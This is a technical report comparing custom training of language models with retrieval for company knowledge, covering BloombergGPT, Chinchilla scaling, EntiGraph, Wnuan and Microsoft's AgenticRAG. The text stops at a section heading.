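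Futurum Group asked 818 decision-makers at companies with at least $100 million in revenue why AI projects fail (*Enterprise Data Analytics Survey Finds 59% Investing in Semantic Layers*, 2026). The most common answer, at 12.0 percent, was the complexity of MLOps, the work of deploying, monitoring and updating machine-learning models. Difficulties with integration came second at 10.5 percent. These results suggest that no single cause explains most failures. A company that trains its own model takes on more MLOps, because it has to test and update the model itself.

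Poor data quality ranked below both causes in Futurum's survey but first in another. AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Data quality & availability top list of AI adoption barriers* reports that 52 percent of more than 200 professionals named data quality and availability as a leading challenge. Lack of expertise followed at 49 percent, and 30 percent named resistance to change. That survey asked about obstacles to adopting AI, not reasons for failure, and evidently let people choose several answers.

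### Which causes training could remove

All these studies rely heavily on what people say about their own organisations, and none compares similar projects with and without custom training. They therefore cannot show how many failures training would have prevented. We can still judge from how each method works which of the reported causes it could address. A "no" in both right-hand columns below means that no model could remove the cause.

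| Cause | Reported by | Could a custom-trained model remove it? | Could retrieval or better integration remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool forgets corrections and preferences | Challapally and colleagues | Only at the next retraining | Yes, by saving them as text |
| Users must supply the context each time | Challapally and colleagues | Partly, for knowledge that rarely changes | Yes |
| The output is poor | Challapally and colleagues | Yes, if the model lacks a skill | Yes, if the model lacks a fact |
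| The task depends on private rules of thumb | Challapally and colleagues | Yes, with enough good examples | Yes, if someone has written the rules down |
| The tool does not fit existing software and workflows | Challapally and colleagues; Futurum Group | No | Yes |
| The technology is not ready for the task | RAND | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Models are hard to deploy and maintain | Futurum Group; RAND | No, it adds work | Partly, if a vendor runs the model |
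| Data is poor or missing | RAND; Futurum Group; AI, Data & Analytics Network | No | No |
| Skilled staff are scarce | Futurum Group; AI, Data & Analytics Network | No | No |
| Employees resist new tools | Challapally and colleagues; AI, Data & Analytics Network | No | No |
| Leaders give too little support or direction | Challapally and colleagues; RAND | No | No |
| The company leaves an unsuitable process unchanged | Tinkoff and colleagues; MCPBundles; ITPro | No | No |

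The case for training is strongest in the rows on poor output and private rules of thumb. Either problem could explain the complaint that a tool does not know the business, but so could a missing connection to the company's files. Suppose the factory's assistant gives the wrong answer about fault code F-317. An engineer can paste the current manual page into the prompt and ask again. If the answer is now right, the model can use the page when it has it, and the factory needs to fix the search that should have found it.

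The factory can run the same check on scripts in its private control language. If the model still writes faulty scripts when given the full command list and good examples, it probably lacks a skill. Training is then a serious option, though a stronger general model might also work.

Companies have put AI into use without training it. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), by researchers at Berkeley, IBM and other institutions, combines 20 case studies with a survey of 86 practitioners working on deployed systems. It found that 70 percent relied on prompting off-the-shelf models without tuning the weights. This doesn't prove that prompting works better, because the study covered only systems already in use. If 70 percent of abandoned agents also ran on untuned models, tuning may have made no difference.

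### Why bad data harms both methods

Patience reports that 42 percent of respondents to Futurum's survey spent more than half their time maintaining and organising data instead of using it. The figure measures workload, not data quality, and people who manage data for a living might spend their time this way even in a well-run company. But they are often the people who would have to prepare a training set, and many have little time to spare.

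Moving from retrieval to training does not fix a company's bad data. Suppose the factory has kept both editions of its manual, and employees have copied the old instruction for F-317 into dozens of emails. With retrieval, a reader who follows the link to an old email can see its date and have it deleted, so later searches won't return it. If a model is trained on the same files, the old instruction appears dozens of times in its training data and the new one perhaps once, so the model will tend to learn the old one. Deleting the emails afterwards will not correct the model.

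Records can also contain errors that checking their dates won't catch. If technicians have been choosing "clogged filter" on the repair form because it is the first option in the menu, a model trained on the repair logs will learn to repeat that diagnosis. A test set drawn from the same logs would score it as correct. A system that retrieves entries from the logs would spread the error too, but an engineer could read those entries and notice that they all looked alike.

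Patience thinks Forge's data tools make it easier to start a training project but don't solve the problem of governance. Software can find two conflicting instructions for F-317, but someone with authority at the factory still has to decide which one applies. He considers early customers such as ASML and Ericsson atypical because they already have well-structured data and the staff to manage a training programme.

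## BloombergGPT: a model trained from scratch on a company's archive

Bloomberg had the organised data and technical staff that most companies lack. It sells financial information, mainly through the Bloomberg Terminal, and its analysts have collected and curated financial documents for forty years. In March 2023 it presented BloombergGPT, a language model its researchers had trained from scratch. No other company's attempt at this is as well documented, because the paper *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes the failed training runs as well as the results.

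### What went into the model

BloombergGPT has 50.6 billion weights. The team gathered 709 billion tokens of text, of which 363 billion were financial and 345 billion came from public collections such as Wikipedia. Training stopped after 569 billion tokens, about 80 percent of one pass through the data, because the model was no longer improving on text it had not seen.

Most of the financial text came from outside the company. Web pages from sites Bloomberg considered financially relevant supplied 298 billion tokens, other news sources 38 billion, company filings 14 billion and press releases 9 billion. Bloomberg's own articles and analyses supplied about 5 billion, or 0.7 percent of all the training data. Like Phoenix, the Singaporean model, BloombergGPT is therefore a better test of specialising in a subject than of learning one organisation's private knowledge.

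The successful run took about 53 days on 512 Nvidia A100 processors. *FinGPT* (2023), a paper on open financial models, estimates that it used 650,000 processor-hours and cost $2.67 million. That estimate covers only processor time for the successful run, so it excludes the failed runs, salaries and data collection.

In the first failed run, the team fed the financial documents to the model in order of date, hoping that newer facts would override older ones, as the press factory would want for fault code F-317. After a week the model had almost stopped improving. The team then shuffled the data, without finding out whether the ordering had caused the problem. The second run became unstable after several days, and four attempts to fix it failed. The researchers started again with more cautious settings, and training ran smoothly for 42 days before they had to intervene.

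### Results against the models of its day

Wu and colleagues compared BloombergGPT with three general models whose weights they could download: GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights), OPT (66 billion) and BLOOM (176 billion). BloombergGPT came first on four of five public financial tasks and missed first place on the fifth by 0.2 points. Its average score was 62.5. BLOOM, which took more than twice as much computing power to train, had the next-best average, 54.4.

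BloombergGPT's lead was much larger on Bloomberg's internal sentiment tests, in which models classify a text as positive, negative or neutral about a company or country. On news about companies, it scored 80 and none of the other models scored above 21. Guessing at random among the three labels would score at least 33, so the other models were probably mishandling the task itself, and the gap exaggerates how much financial knowledge they lacked.

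The internal tests on names are more informative. BLOOM was slightly better at picking out the people, places and organisations in a text, averaging 64.8 to BloombergGPT's 62.6. When the models had to give the stock ticker of each company mentioned, BloombergGPT averaged 64.8, compared with 58.8 for the best rival. That task depends on knowing which ticker belongs to which company, which a model can learn from financial text.

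After seeing three examples, BloombergGPT could also turn plain English requests into Bloomberg Query Language, the company's own language for retrieving data. This task resembles the factory's problem with its control language. Wu and colleagues did not report how the other models did with the same examples, so it is unclear how much the financial training helped.

In another demonstration, the models had to name companies' chief executives. BloombergGPT correctly named Jane Fraser at Citigroup, while GPT-NeoX named her predecessor. BloombergGPT also named Greg Becker at Silicon Valley Bank, but he lost his job when the bank collapsed in the month the paper came out.

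BloombergGPT scored 39.2 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. That was about the same as BLOOM and below the 43.9 of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020. Stronger general models already existed, such as DeepMind's 70-billion-weight Chinchilla, which had scored 67.6 a year earlier, but Bloomberg could not run them.

### GPT-4 on the same tasks

OpenAI also released GPT-4 in March 2023. Within months, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested it on the five public tasks from Bloomberg's paper and listed results for small models built or fine-tuned for a single task. The last row of the table gives the percentage of correct answers. The other rows give F1 scores, which penalise both wrong and missed labels and have a maximum of 100.

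| Task | Best of GPT-NeoX, OPT and BLOOM | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model for that task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 50 | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a named target in news and microblogs | 53 | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 79 | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Answering questions about earnings reports | 36 | 43 | 76 | 61 |

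GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks, by 35, 13, 4 and 33 points, and scored 4 points lower on finding names. Even the older model behind ChatGPT beat BloombergGPT on both sentiment tasks and on the questions about earnings reports.

The comparison is not exact. Li and colleagues had no access to BloombergGPT, so they copied its scores from Bloomberg's paper, and their version of the headline test had six categories instead of nine. GPT-4's 4-point lead on that test therefore means little, as does its 4-point deficit on the names test, which had only 98 sentences. GPT-4 may also have seen some of the public test material in training. Its 33-point lead on earnings reports is harder to dismiss. Each question in that test builds on earlier ones, and Bloomberg gave its model the correct earlier answers, while GPT-4 had to work from its own, including any mistakes.

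Li and colleagues did not have Bloomberg's internal tests, where BloombergGPT's lead was largest, so they could not check whether GPT-4 would have won there too.

### What Bloomberg built next

Wu and colleagues wrote about developing products based on the technology. Three years later, in A-Team Insight's interview *Inside Bloomberg’s ASKB Roadmap*, Wayne Barlow, Bloomberg's head of Terminal products, said that BloombergGPT "was a research model" and that no Bloomberg product uses it. He said Bloomberg uses a mix of commercial models, open-weight models and smaller custom models that it builds itself. The smaller models are useful where speed matters.

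ASKB, the Terminal's new conversational interface, runs on this mixture. Several agents search Bloomberg's content in parallel and link their answers to the underlying documents, according to The TRADE's *Bloomberg embeds agentic AI into the Terminal*. They can access 400 million documents, according to Technology Magazine (2026). When an answer contains a figure, ASKB can show the Bloomberg Query Language code that produced it. Bloomberg made the system generally available in October 2026 (Bloomberg, *De volgende evolutie van ASKB*, 2026).

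The archive has thus gone from training material to something that agents search. In September, Bloomberg also launched a connection that lets clients who prefer other models use its licensed data in their own AI applications (Bloomberg, 2026).

Barlow did not say why Bloomberg left BloombergGPT out of its products. The company publishes no accuracy figures for ASKB, so outsiders cannot tell how much better it is than an updated BloombergGPT with the same search tools would have been.

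### How much text a new model needs

Few companies have as much text as Bloomberg. Suppose a large manufacturer has five million documents averaging 1,000 tokens each, or 5 billion tokens in total. That is about as much as Bloomberg had of its own writing. A common rule is to use about 20 training tokens for each weight, so this archive suits a model with only 250 million weights, a sixth the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. A model as large as BloombergGPT would need about a trillion tokens, or a billion such documents.

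The rule comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. One of the lead authors was Arthur Mensch, who later co-founded Mistral. They wanted to know how best to spend a fixed amount of computing power. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a given budget a larger model gets less text. After training more than 400 models, they described the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, with this formula:

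L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it reads more text. The exponents α and β turned out to be nearly equal, so the ratio of the best D to the best N hardly changes as both grow. With both exponents at 0.35, that ratio is (B/A) to the power 1/0.35. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that a B of about 2.85 times A then gives the familiar ratio of 20.

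Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction by training Chinchilla with the same computing power as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Chinchilla had a quarter as many weights, was trained on more than four times as much text, and did better on nearly every test.

The rule is meant to make the best use of computing power, and a company can depart from it with only a small increase in loss. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) gives a formula for that increase. By that formula, a model with a billion weights trained on the manufacturer's 5 billion tokens would have a loss only about 1 percent higher than the best model trained with the same computing power. But a larger model does not make up for missing text, because the third term in the loss depends only on D, the number of training tokens.

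Developers now often train on far more than 20 tokens per weight, because a small model trained on more text is cheaper to run than a larger one. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per weight, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). At that ratio, the manufacturer's archive would suit a model with fewer than 3 million weights.

The evidence for the rule also has gaps. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, and they never trained a model on the same text twice, though a company could repeat its best documents. Most importantly, the rule is for models that start from random weights. A model that can already handle English and arithmetic can learn from far less data, so 5 billion tokens may be plenty for continued pretraining.

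This is why practitioners who discussed Forge online at its launch doubted that "pretraining" could mean training a model from scratch. One was sure that customers did not have nearly enough clean data for a new foundation model and suspected that Mistral meant fine-tuning. Another asked how a model could learn to reason from one company's documents, unless the company was the size of AT&T.

A company can add public text to its own, as Bloomberg did. Bloomberg still had less text than the roughly 1.1 trillion tokens its computing budget called for, because the team did not want financial text to fall below half of the total. A manufacturer with 5 billion tokens of its own would have to accept a far smaller share, and would use most of its computing to teach the model things that any open-weight model has already learned.

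### Does the case count against all custom training?

One could conclude from BloombergGPT that companies should not train models at all. On questions about earnings reports, it beat the best of the open-weight models by 7 points, and GPT-4 then beat it by 33. If general progress improves results that much more than specialisation does, a company should rent the newest model and spend its money on making its documents searchable. A company that adapts an open-weight model still risks falling behind, because the adapted model keeps roughly the general ability of its base while rented models improve. To catch up, the company has to train and test again on a newer base. Bloomberg, which has more than 400 AI engineers, now relies partly on other companies' models.

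However, the comparison with GPT-4 did not isolate the effect of training on financial text. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have done better because it was larger. OpenAI had also trained it to follow instructions and used human feedback to improve its answers, while Wu and colleagues left fine-tuning BloombergGPT for later. A fair test would compare a general model with a copy of it trained further on financial text.

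Li and colleagues' results for small models also favour custom training. A fine-tuned version of BERT, a Google model from 2018, beat GPT-4 by 9 points at labelling headlines, and another small fine-tuned model beat it by the same margin at identifying how two companies or people in a filing are related. The best system for finding names used an older statistical method. It scored 83 after training on similar financial agreements but only 17 after training on general text. These were narrow labelling tasks, and GPT-4 is now more than three years old, so frontier models may have closed the gaps.

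This evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that BloombergGPT counts against training from scratch at one fixed moment. Bloomberg still builds small custom models. Companies that adapt open-weight models, such as C3 AI, Thomson Reuters and Cursor, can switch to a better base model when one appears and reuse their training data and tests. Bloomberg could also have reused its data, but it would have had to pay again to train the model's general abilities.

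A newer general model can still outperform an adapted one, and the company then has to decide whether another round of training is worth the cost. To decide, the company can run each new general model on its private tests, with the relevant documents supplied. If the factory's adapted model writes working control scripts 90 percent of the time and a new rented model does so 92 percent of the time with the command list in its prompt, script quality no longer justifies retraining.

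## Training a model on a document collection: the EntiGraph and Wnuan experiments

Adapting an existing model takes far less text than Bloomberg used, but the press factory may have only a few hundred manuals, and many of their facts appear just once. Several research groups have tested whether a model can learn a collection this small well enough to answer questions closed-book, and whether that works better than retrieval.

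### Early results favoured retrieval

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) compared continued pretraining with retrieval on facts that were new to three small open-weight models. GPT-4 wrote 910 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia passages about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended. With neither method, Mistral 7B answered 48.1 percent correctly. Continued pretraining on the passages raised this to only 50.4 percent, while retrieval raised it to 87.5 percent.

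When the team added ten paraphrases of each passage to the training text, the closed-book score rose to 58.8 percent. Models apparently need to see a fact in many wordings before they can recall it. The test suited retrieval, though, because each question came from a single passage that the search could find.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found that their model learned unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones during fine-tuning. As it learned the unfamiliar facts, it gave more wrong answers to questions it had previously answered correctly.

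### How EntiGraph multiplies a small collection

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, started from the same problem of wording. A model learns linear algebra easily because the internet explains it in thousands of ways, in lecture notes, forum answers and code. A private manual explains each thing once. Their method, EntiGraph, uses a language model to write the missing explanations:

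1. The model reads a document and lists its entities, which can be people, places, objects or ideas. In the factory's manual these might include F-317, the coolant filter and the pump.
2. For pairs of entities and some groups of three, the model reads the document again and writes a text about how they relate in it.
3. The researchers collect these texts and continue pretraining a second model on them.

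A document with 50 entities has 1,225 pairs, so even a short one can produce a great deal of text.

The source collection was 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo used them to write 455 million tokens of synthetic text, 350 for every original token. Yang and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion weights, on two passes through the synthetic text. To limit forgetting, they drew a tenth of the training data from general text. Training took about 41 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors. This would cost roughly $1,000 at a rental price of $3 per processor-hour, not counting the cost of the synthetic text.

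### What the model learned

The articles come from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with 4,609 four-option questions about them. Yang and colleagues added the article's title and author to each question so that a model could identify the article without being given its text.

Training on the EntiGraph text raised Llama's closed-book accuracy from 39.49 to 56.22 percent. Training on the original articles alone made the model slightly worse. Paraphrases helped a little, but their benefit faded quickly, and the team stopped producing them at 38 million tokens.

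With EntiGraph, accuracy grew logarithmically with the amount of synthetic text, so each doubling of the text added about the same number of points.

Yang and colleagues explain this growth with a simplified model of a network of entities. Suppose one chapter of the manual says that F-317 concerns the coolant filter, and another says that the filter sits behind panel 4. Training on the manual teaches those two links but not the one between F-317 and panel 4. A synthetic text about that pair states it outright. If p is the share of all possible links that the documents state, and C is the share that someone could work out from them, accuracy after t synthetic texts is roughly

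Acc(t) ≈ p + C(1 − Σ μₖ(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here μₖ is the share of links in group k, and aₖ is the chance that one more text supplies a link from that group. Links with a high aₖ fill in early, then growth slows and levels off. In this model, no amount of synthetic text can teach a fact that the documents neither state nor imply.

*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) reports a test of whether Llama had picked up GPT-4's knowledge instead of learning from the articles. Yang had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model about as capable as the one in training, write the texts. Accuracy started lower but grew at the same rate, and it eventually passed the 51.30 percent that GPT-4 Turbo scored closed-book. A company could therefore generate the text on its own machines, without sending its manuals to a vendor.

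The researchers also checked the synthetic text for errors. They read 150 randomly chosen sentences and classed about half as subjective. The source articles supported 94.4 percent of the factual sentences that remained. That error rate may be tolerable for essays and short stories, but a factory would have to check any sentence that tells an operator what to do.

EntiGraph also raised accuracy on a smaller, more technical collection of 15 Coursera lecture transcripts, from 48.26 to 53.87 percent.

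### The same model with a search system

Yang and colleagues' retrieval baseline used an OpenAI embedding model to find candidate passages and a second model to rank them. The top eight passages included one from the right article for 99.63 percent of questions.

With this system, Llama without EntiGraph training scored 60.35 percent, 20.86 points above its closed-book score. EntiGraph training alone had raised that closed-book score by 16.73 points, 80 percent as much. The trained model with retrieval scored 62.60 percent, better than either method alone.

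However, Llama still missed about four in ten questions, even though the search almost always found the right article. GPT-4 scored 86.09 percent when given the whole article. Much of the difficulty evidently lay in understanding the text, and a stronger general model was far better at that. For a company choosing between training a small model and renting a large one, this 23-point gap matters more than the 2 points that training added to Llama's score with retrieval.

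### Newer recipes that beat retrieval

*Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested EntiGraph and three other ways of generating training data on the same articles, using a newer Llama of the same size and up to 700 million synthetic tokens. All four methods levelled off at least 4.6 percent (relative) below retrieval. The steady growth that Yang and colleagues saw up to 455 million tokens may therefore not continue much further.

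Han and colleagues got past this limit by training on equal amounts of synthetic documents and synthetic questions with explained answers. They suggest that the model learns facts mainly from the documents and learns how to recall them mainly from the questions. To test this, they replaced the questions about the articles with questions about medical records. The model still learned more than it did from documents alone, although questions about the articles worked best. They also had the model that wrote the documents focus each one on a particular question, which made the documents more varied.

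The full recipe raised Llama's closed-book accuracy to 68.2 percent, compared with 65.3 percent for the untrained model with retrieval. Han and colleagues also tried the recipe on medical records and companies' financial reports, and with a second model, Qwen3 8B. The trained models beat retrieval in five of the six combinations, but some leads were small. Llama's 1.2-point lead on the medical test was about five questions out of 400. On the financial reports, the collection most like a company's own files, Llama beat retrieval by 4.6 points, but Qwen trailed it by 3.3. That test had only 150 questions.

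Adding retrieval to the trained models improved all six results. On the medical records, it raised Llama from 71.2 to 80.3 percent.

Lighter training can also do well on very small collections. In *Data Quality over Capacity* (2026), a LoRA adapter trained on 15 documents recalled 84.2 percent of the answers. The base model scored about 25 points lower with a simple word-matching search, which ranked the right passage first only 53 percent of the time, and about 19 points lower with the right passage in its prompt. Part of the adapter's lead may come from practice at answering questions, which the base model did not have. Better training data brought the largest improvement, 28 points. *DKL* (2026) reports a method that needs less synthetic text. With an eighth of the data, its results with retrieval were only 2.24 percent lower.

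### Wnuan: training on a real company's documents

Stories and public financial reports are a rough substitute for internal documents. *Wnuan* (Shi, Qiu and colleagues, August 2026) used a real company's policies, technical standards and operating procedures. The company was apparently the Beijing District Heating Group, which employs one member of the team. The others work mainly at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

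The team first turned about 5,500 files into 221,294 questions and answers. Software split the files into passages, and a language model picked a named subject in each and wrote a question about it. The question had to make sense to someone who had never seen the passage, so "What does the above rule require?" would fail. Another model answered from the passage, and filters removed pairs that were unclear or unsupported by the passage. Finally, Qwen3-32B, the model the team planned to train, reworded the answers in its own style. The team used a reworded answer only if its meaning stayed close to the original.

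The model trained on the questions and answers gave acceptable answers to 83.45 percent of the test questions, compared with 52.33 percent for the model trained on plain passages and 52.76 percent for the model without training. Training on the questions and answers used 28 percent more computing than training on the passages, but that is unlikely to explain a gain of 31 points. Yang and colleagues had also found that training on the original text did not help. A company that continues pretraining a model on its manuals without first converting them may therefore get little for its money.

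### Choosing how much general data to replay

Shi and colleagues next fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3-32B on the company's examples mixed with general ones (replay). They tried five amounts of replay and measured the effect on three public tests: MMLU for academic knowledge in English, C-Eval for academic knowledge in Chinese, and IFEval for following instructions. All scores below are percentages.

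| General examples per 100 company examples | Acceptable answers about the company | MMLU | C-Eval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.8 | 89.2 | 87.9 | 88.8 |
| 0 | 82.0 | 85.6 | 81.9 | 79.0 |
| 4.5 | 80.6 | 85.0 | 81.7 | 83.2 |
| 22.6 | 81.1 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 82.0 |
| 48.3 | 80.1 | 85.5 | 81.9 | 86.5 |
| 96.7 | 80.3 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 80.0 |

The team chose 48.3 general examples per 100, which had the best average score on the public tests. With that ratio, the model scored about 2 points lower on the company's questions than it did with no replay.

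The team chose the amount of replay almost entirely by IFEval score, because MMLU and C-Eval scores barely changed with it. The IFEval scores follow no clear pattern, and the team trained only one model at each setting, so the peak at 48.3 may be partly luck. Even at the chosen setting, replay did not fully prevent forgetting, and the model lost 6 points on C-Eval and nearly 4 on MMLU.

### Reinforcement learning on the remaining errors

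After fine-tuning, the team ran the model on 230,183 training questions and kept the 56,147 it still got wrong. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote five answers to each of these questions, and another language model scored them. Correctness counted for 60 percent of the score and use of the required format for 10 percent. Logic, professional wording and brevity together made up the other 30 percent.

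The team used GRPO, which can only reinforce answers that the model produces. After fine-tuning on the facts, the model could include a correct answer among its five answers. Training on questions the model had answered wrongly also helped. In a separate comparison with the same number of training steps, it led to 89.39 percent acceptable answers, compared with 86.42 percent for training on an equally large random sample of questions.

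The final test, WnuanBench, has 707 questions prepared by company staff. A panel of language models graded the answers, and a company expert agreed with the panel on 90.5 percent of a sample of 147. Fully and partly correct answers both count as acceptable. Shi and colleagues also published an average score that gives half credit for partly correct answers. The share of fully correct answers is twice that average minus the acceptable rate.

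| Model, closed-book | Acceptable | Fully correct | Containing unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 52.8% | 27.9% | 65.9% |
| After fine-tuning | 80.1% | 45.7% | 33.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 65.4% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 39.5% | 34.0% |

The trained model learned a lot about the company, but about a third of its answers were still incomplete or wrong. Many of the errors involved exact numbers, dates, responsible departments, document names and omitted conditions. The meaning of F-317 is a detail of this kind. Shi and colleagues intend Wnuan as an assistant whose answers people check, and rule out using it for automated safety decisions.

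The test questions also closely resembled the training questions. Before training, the team removed exact copies of 698 of the 707 test questions from the training data, but 458 test questions still had a very similar counterpart in the data that remained. The score therefore shows how well the model recalls material it has practised, and the model might do worse on questions unlike those generated for training.

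Reinforcement learning also undid most of the benefit of replay. The IFEval score, which measures how well a model follows instructions, fell from 86.5 to 80.0, about the level of the model fine-tuned without replay. A further round of training on errors did not raise the share of acceptable answers, and it lowered IFEval to 76.0 and raised the share of answers with unsupported facts to 20.9 percent. A company's assistant with this weakness could describe procedures correctly but fail to answer in two sentences or fill in a particular form when asked.

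### When retrieval helps a trained model

Shi and colleagues then gave the models a search system that added five passages to each prompt. It raised the untrained model's share of acceptable answers from 52.8 to 73.0 percent, but lowered the fully trained model's from 91.5 to 81.8 percent. The table includes these results and those of the earlier experiments, but scores are comparable only within a row because the tests and grading differ.

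| Experiment | Trained, closed-book | Untrained, with retrieval | Trained, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| News events, Mistral 7B (Ovadia and colleagues) | 58.8% | 87.5% | 83.0% |
| Articles and books, Llama 3 8B (Yang and colleagues) | 56.2% | 60.4% | 62.6% |
| Articles and books, Llama 3.1 8B (Han and colleagues) | 68.2% | 65.3% | 69.7% |
| Financial reports, Qwen3 8B (Han and colleagues) | 55.5% | 58.8% | 60.2% |
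| Enterprise documents, Qwen3-32B (Shi and colleagues) | 91.5% | 73.0% | 81.8% |

Wnuan's 18-point lead over retrieval is by far the largest, but its search system was weak. For 274 of the 707 questions, none of the five passages came from the right area of the business. On those questions, adding the passages lowered the fully trained model's score by 21 points. Even a passage from the right area may not contain the answer, so the search probably failed on more than 274 questions.

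Wnuan's training also hadn't included examples with retrieved passages in the prompt. On the 433 questions where at least one passage came from the right area, retrieval still lowered its score by 2.5 points, while raising the untrained model's score by 35.8. A company that wants to use both methods should include both relevant and irrelevant retrieved passages in the training examples, so that the model learns when to rely on them. It could also leave passages out when the search finds no good match, as Shi and colleagues suggest, or use an agent that can search again.

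### What carries over to a company

These experiments show that a modest set of private documents can be trained into a model's weights. They are weaker evidence on whether a company should do this, because the trained models beat retrieval systems that used small or medium-sized models to read the passages. On the QuALITY articles, the best model that Han and colleagues trained scored 73.6 percent with retrieval. GPT-4 had scored 86.09 percent two years earlier with the article in its prompt. The two studies used different prompts, but that is unlikely to explain the 12-point difference.

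Wnuan's comparison with GPT-5.4 is inconclusive because the company's files could not leave its controlled environment, so GPT-5.4 and the other outside models received only the questions. But the team had also trained a version of DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model with 671 billion weights, inside that environment. Before training, DeepSeek gave acceptable answers to 60.4 percent of the questions without documents. Testing the untrained DeepSeek with a good search system would have shown how well the company could do without training a model or sending its files to anyone.

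The size of a company's archive is another obstacle. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) tests retrieval systems on an artificial company archive of about 500,000 documents, of the kinds found in Slack, Gmail, Jira and six other workplace programs, whereas EntiGraph started from 265 documents. A manufacturer with 5 billion tokens of documents would need 1.75 trillion synthetic tokens at EntiGraph's ratio, more than the trillion that HTX used for Phoenix's continued pretraining. Two passes through those 1.75 trillion tokens would take about 18 years on the eight processors that Yang and colleagues used. Larger models learn more efficiently. Han and colleagues estimate that a model with 14 billion weights can match retrieval with 102 synthetic tokens per original token, compared with 813 for one with 1.7 billion. Even at the lower ratio, the manufacturer would need 510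 billion synthetic tokens. In practice, it would have to choose a small part of its archive to train on.

It should choose documents that rarely change. All these experiments used fixed collections, and none tested what happens when a document is revised. After EntiGraph training, the old meaning of F-317 might appear in hundreds of synthetic texts that link it to the filter, the pump and every other part on the page. The factory would have to rewrite all those texts before retraining.

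The tests also consist of separate questions, most of which have an answer in the documents. In some of the questions in Sun and colleagues' benchmark, documents conflict or the information is missing, and the right response is to say so. QuALITY's four-option format never allows that response. The tests also don't involve long tasks, such as diagnosing a fault, ordering the part and updating the maintenance record. Such tasks require a model to follow instructions reliably over many steps, an ability Wnuan mostly lost.

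For the factory, these methods are most promising for a short, stable body of knowledge that employees need constantly, such as the rules of its control language. The factory could train a model on those rules and leave the fault codes in the manual.

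## Retrieval by AI agents: Microsoft's AgenticRAG and its limits

Leaving the fault codes in the manual helps only if the model can find the right page. EntiGraph and Wnuan were compared with retrieval systems that searched once and passed five to eight passages to the model. An agent can read what it finds and search again, which makes it harder for a custom-trained model to outperform.

### Why a single search fails

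Basic RAG chooses the passages the model will see before the model has read any of them. Software often splits documents into passages of a fixed length, and *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can break a text in mid-thought. In the factory's manual, the break might fall between the heading "F-317" and the instruction to shut down the press. The second passage then holds the instruction but not the code, so a search for the code can miss it. Longer passages reduce this risk but bring in more irrelevant text, as *RAGSmith* (Kartal, Kose and colleagues, 2025) explains.

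The question and the document may also use different words. Embeddings can match ordinary synonyms, but they work poorly for a company's code names and acronyms if the model has never seen them. Sun and colleagues put such terms into their artificial company archive and worded 125 of their 500 questions to share few words with the document that answers them. One common remedy is to have a model write a hypothetical answer and search for text that resembles it. For F-317, a general model would have to invent that answer, and the search would look for pages that resemble the invention.

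Company documents also resemble one another. Sun and colleagues compared documents from Onyx, the software company behind their benchmark, with each document's ten nearest neighbours. The average similarity was 0.83 out of a maximum of 1, versus 0.69 for a collection of public web pages. Many wrong documents are therefore similar to the right one, including older versions of it. If the search returns only the old edition of the manual, the model receives no indication that a newer one exists.

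Some answers are spread over several files. Sun and colleagues' archive includes groups of four to ten documents that each hold part of an answer, so a system that always gives the model five passages will sometimes miss part of the answer. Other questions need a second search that depends on the result of the first. For example, the meaning of code F-317 on a particular press may depend on which pump the press has, but an operator's question about the code won't mention pumps.

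Tuning the pipeline may not help much. Kartal and colleagues defined 46,080 possible combinations of RAG techniques and used an evolutionary search to look for the best one for each of six subjects. The combinations it found beat plain RAG by only 3.8 percent on average. But the documents came from Wikipedia, which is tidier than a company archive, so tuning had less to improve.

### How AgenticRAG works

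Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRAG*, present a system that Microsoft built on top of its existing search engine for companies. They thank the team behind Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building company agents, for feedback on internal experiments. The system uses an off-the-shelf model with no extra training and gives it four tools:

- **Search** accepts up to five differently worded queries at once. For each, it returns up to ten results with a snippet, a title, a file name and a reference number.
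- **Find** looks for particular words inside one document and returns up to two passages for each.
- **Open** shows up to 1,800 lines of a document, starting at any line the model chooses.
- **Summarize** lets the model write down its findings and list the sources it still needs. The software then deletes the other retrieved text.

After reading the question, the model either calls a tool or answers. If it calls a tool, the software adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. The software forces a summary when the input reaches 128,000 tokens, and it forces an answer after 15 rounds.

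A badly cut passage does less harm here than in basic RAG, because the agent can open the document and read on.

### Results on three public tests

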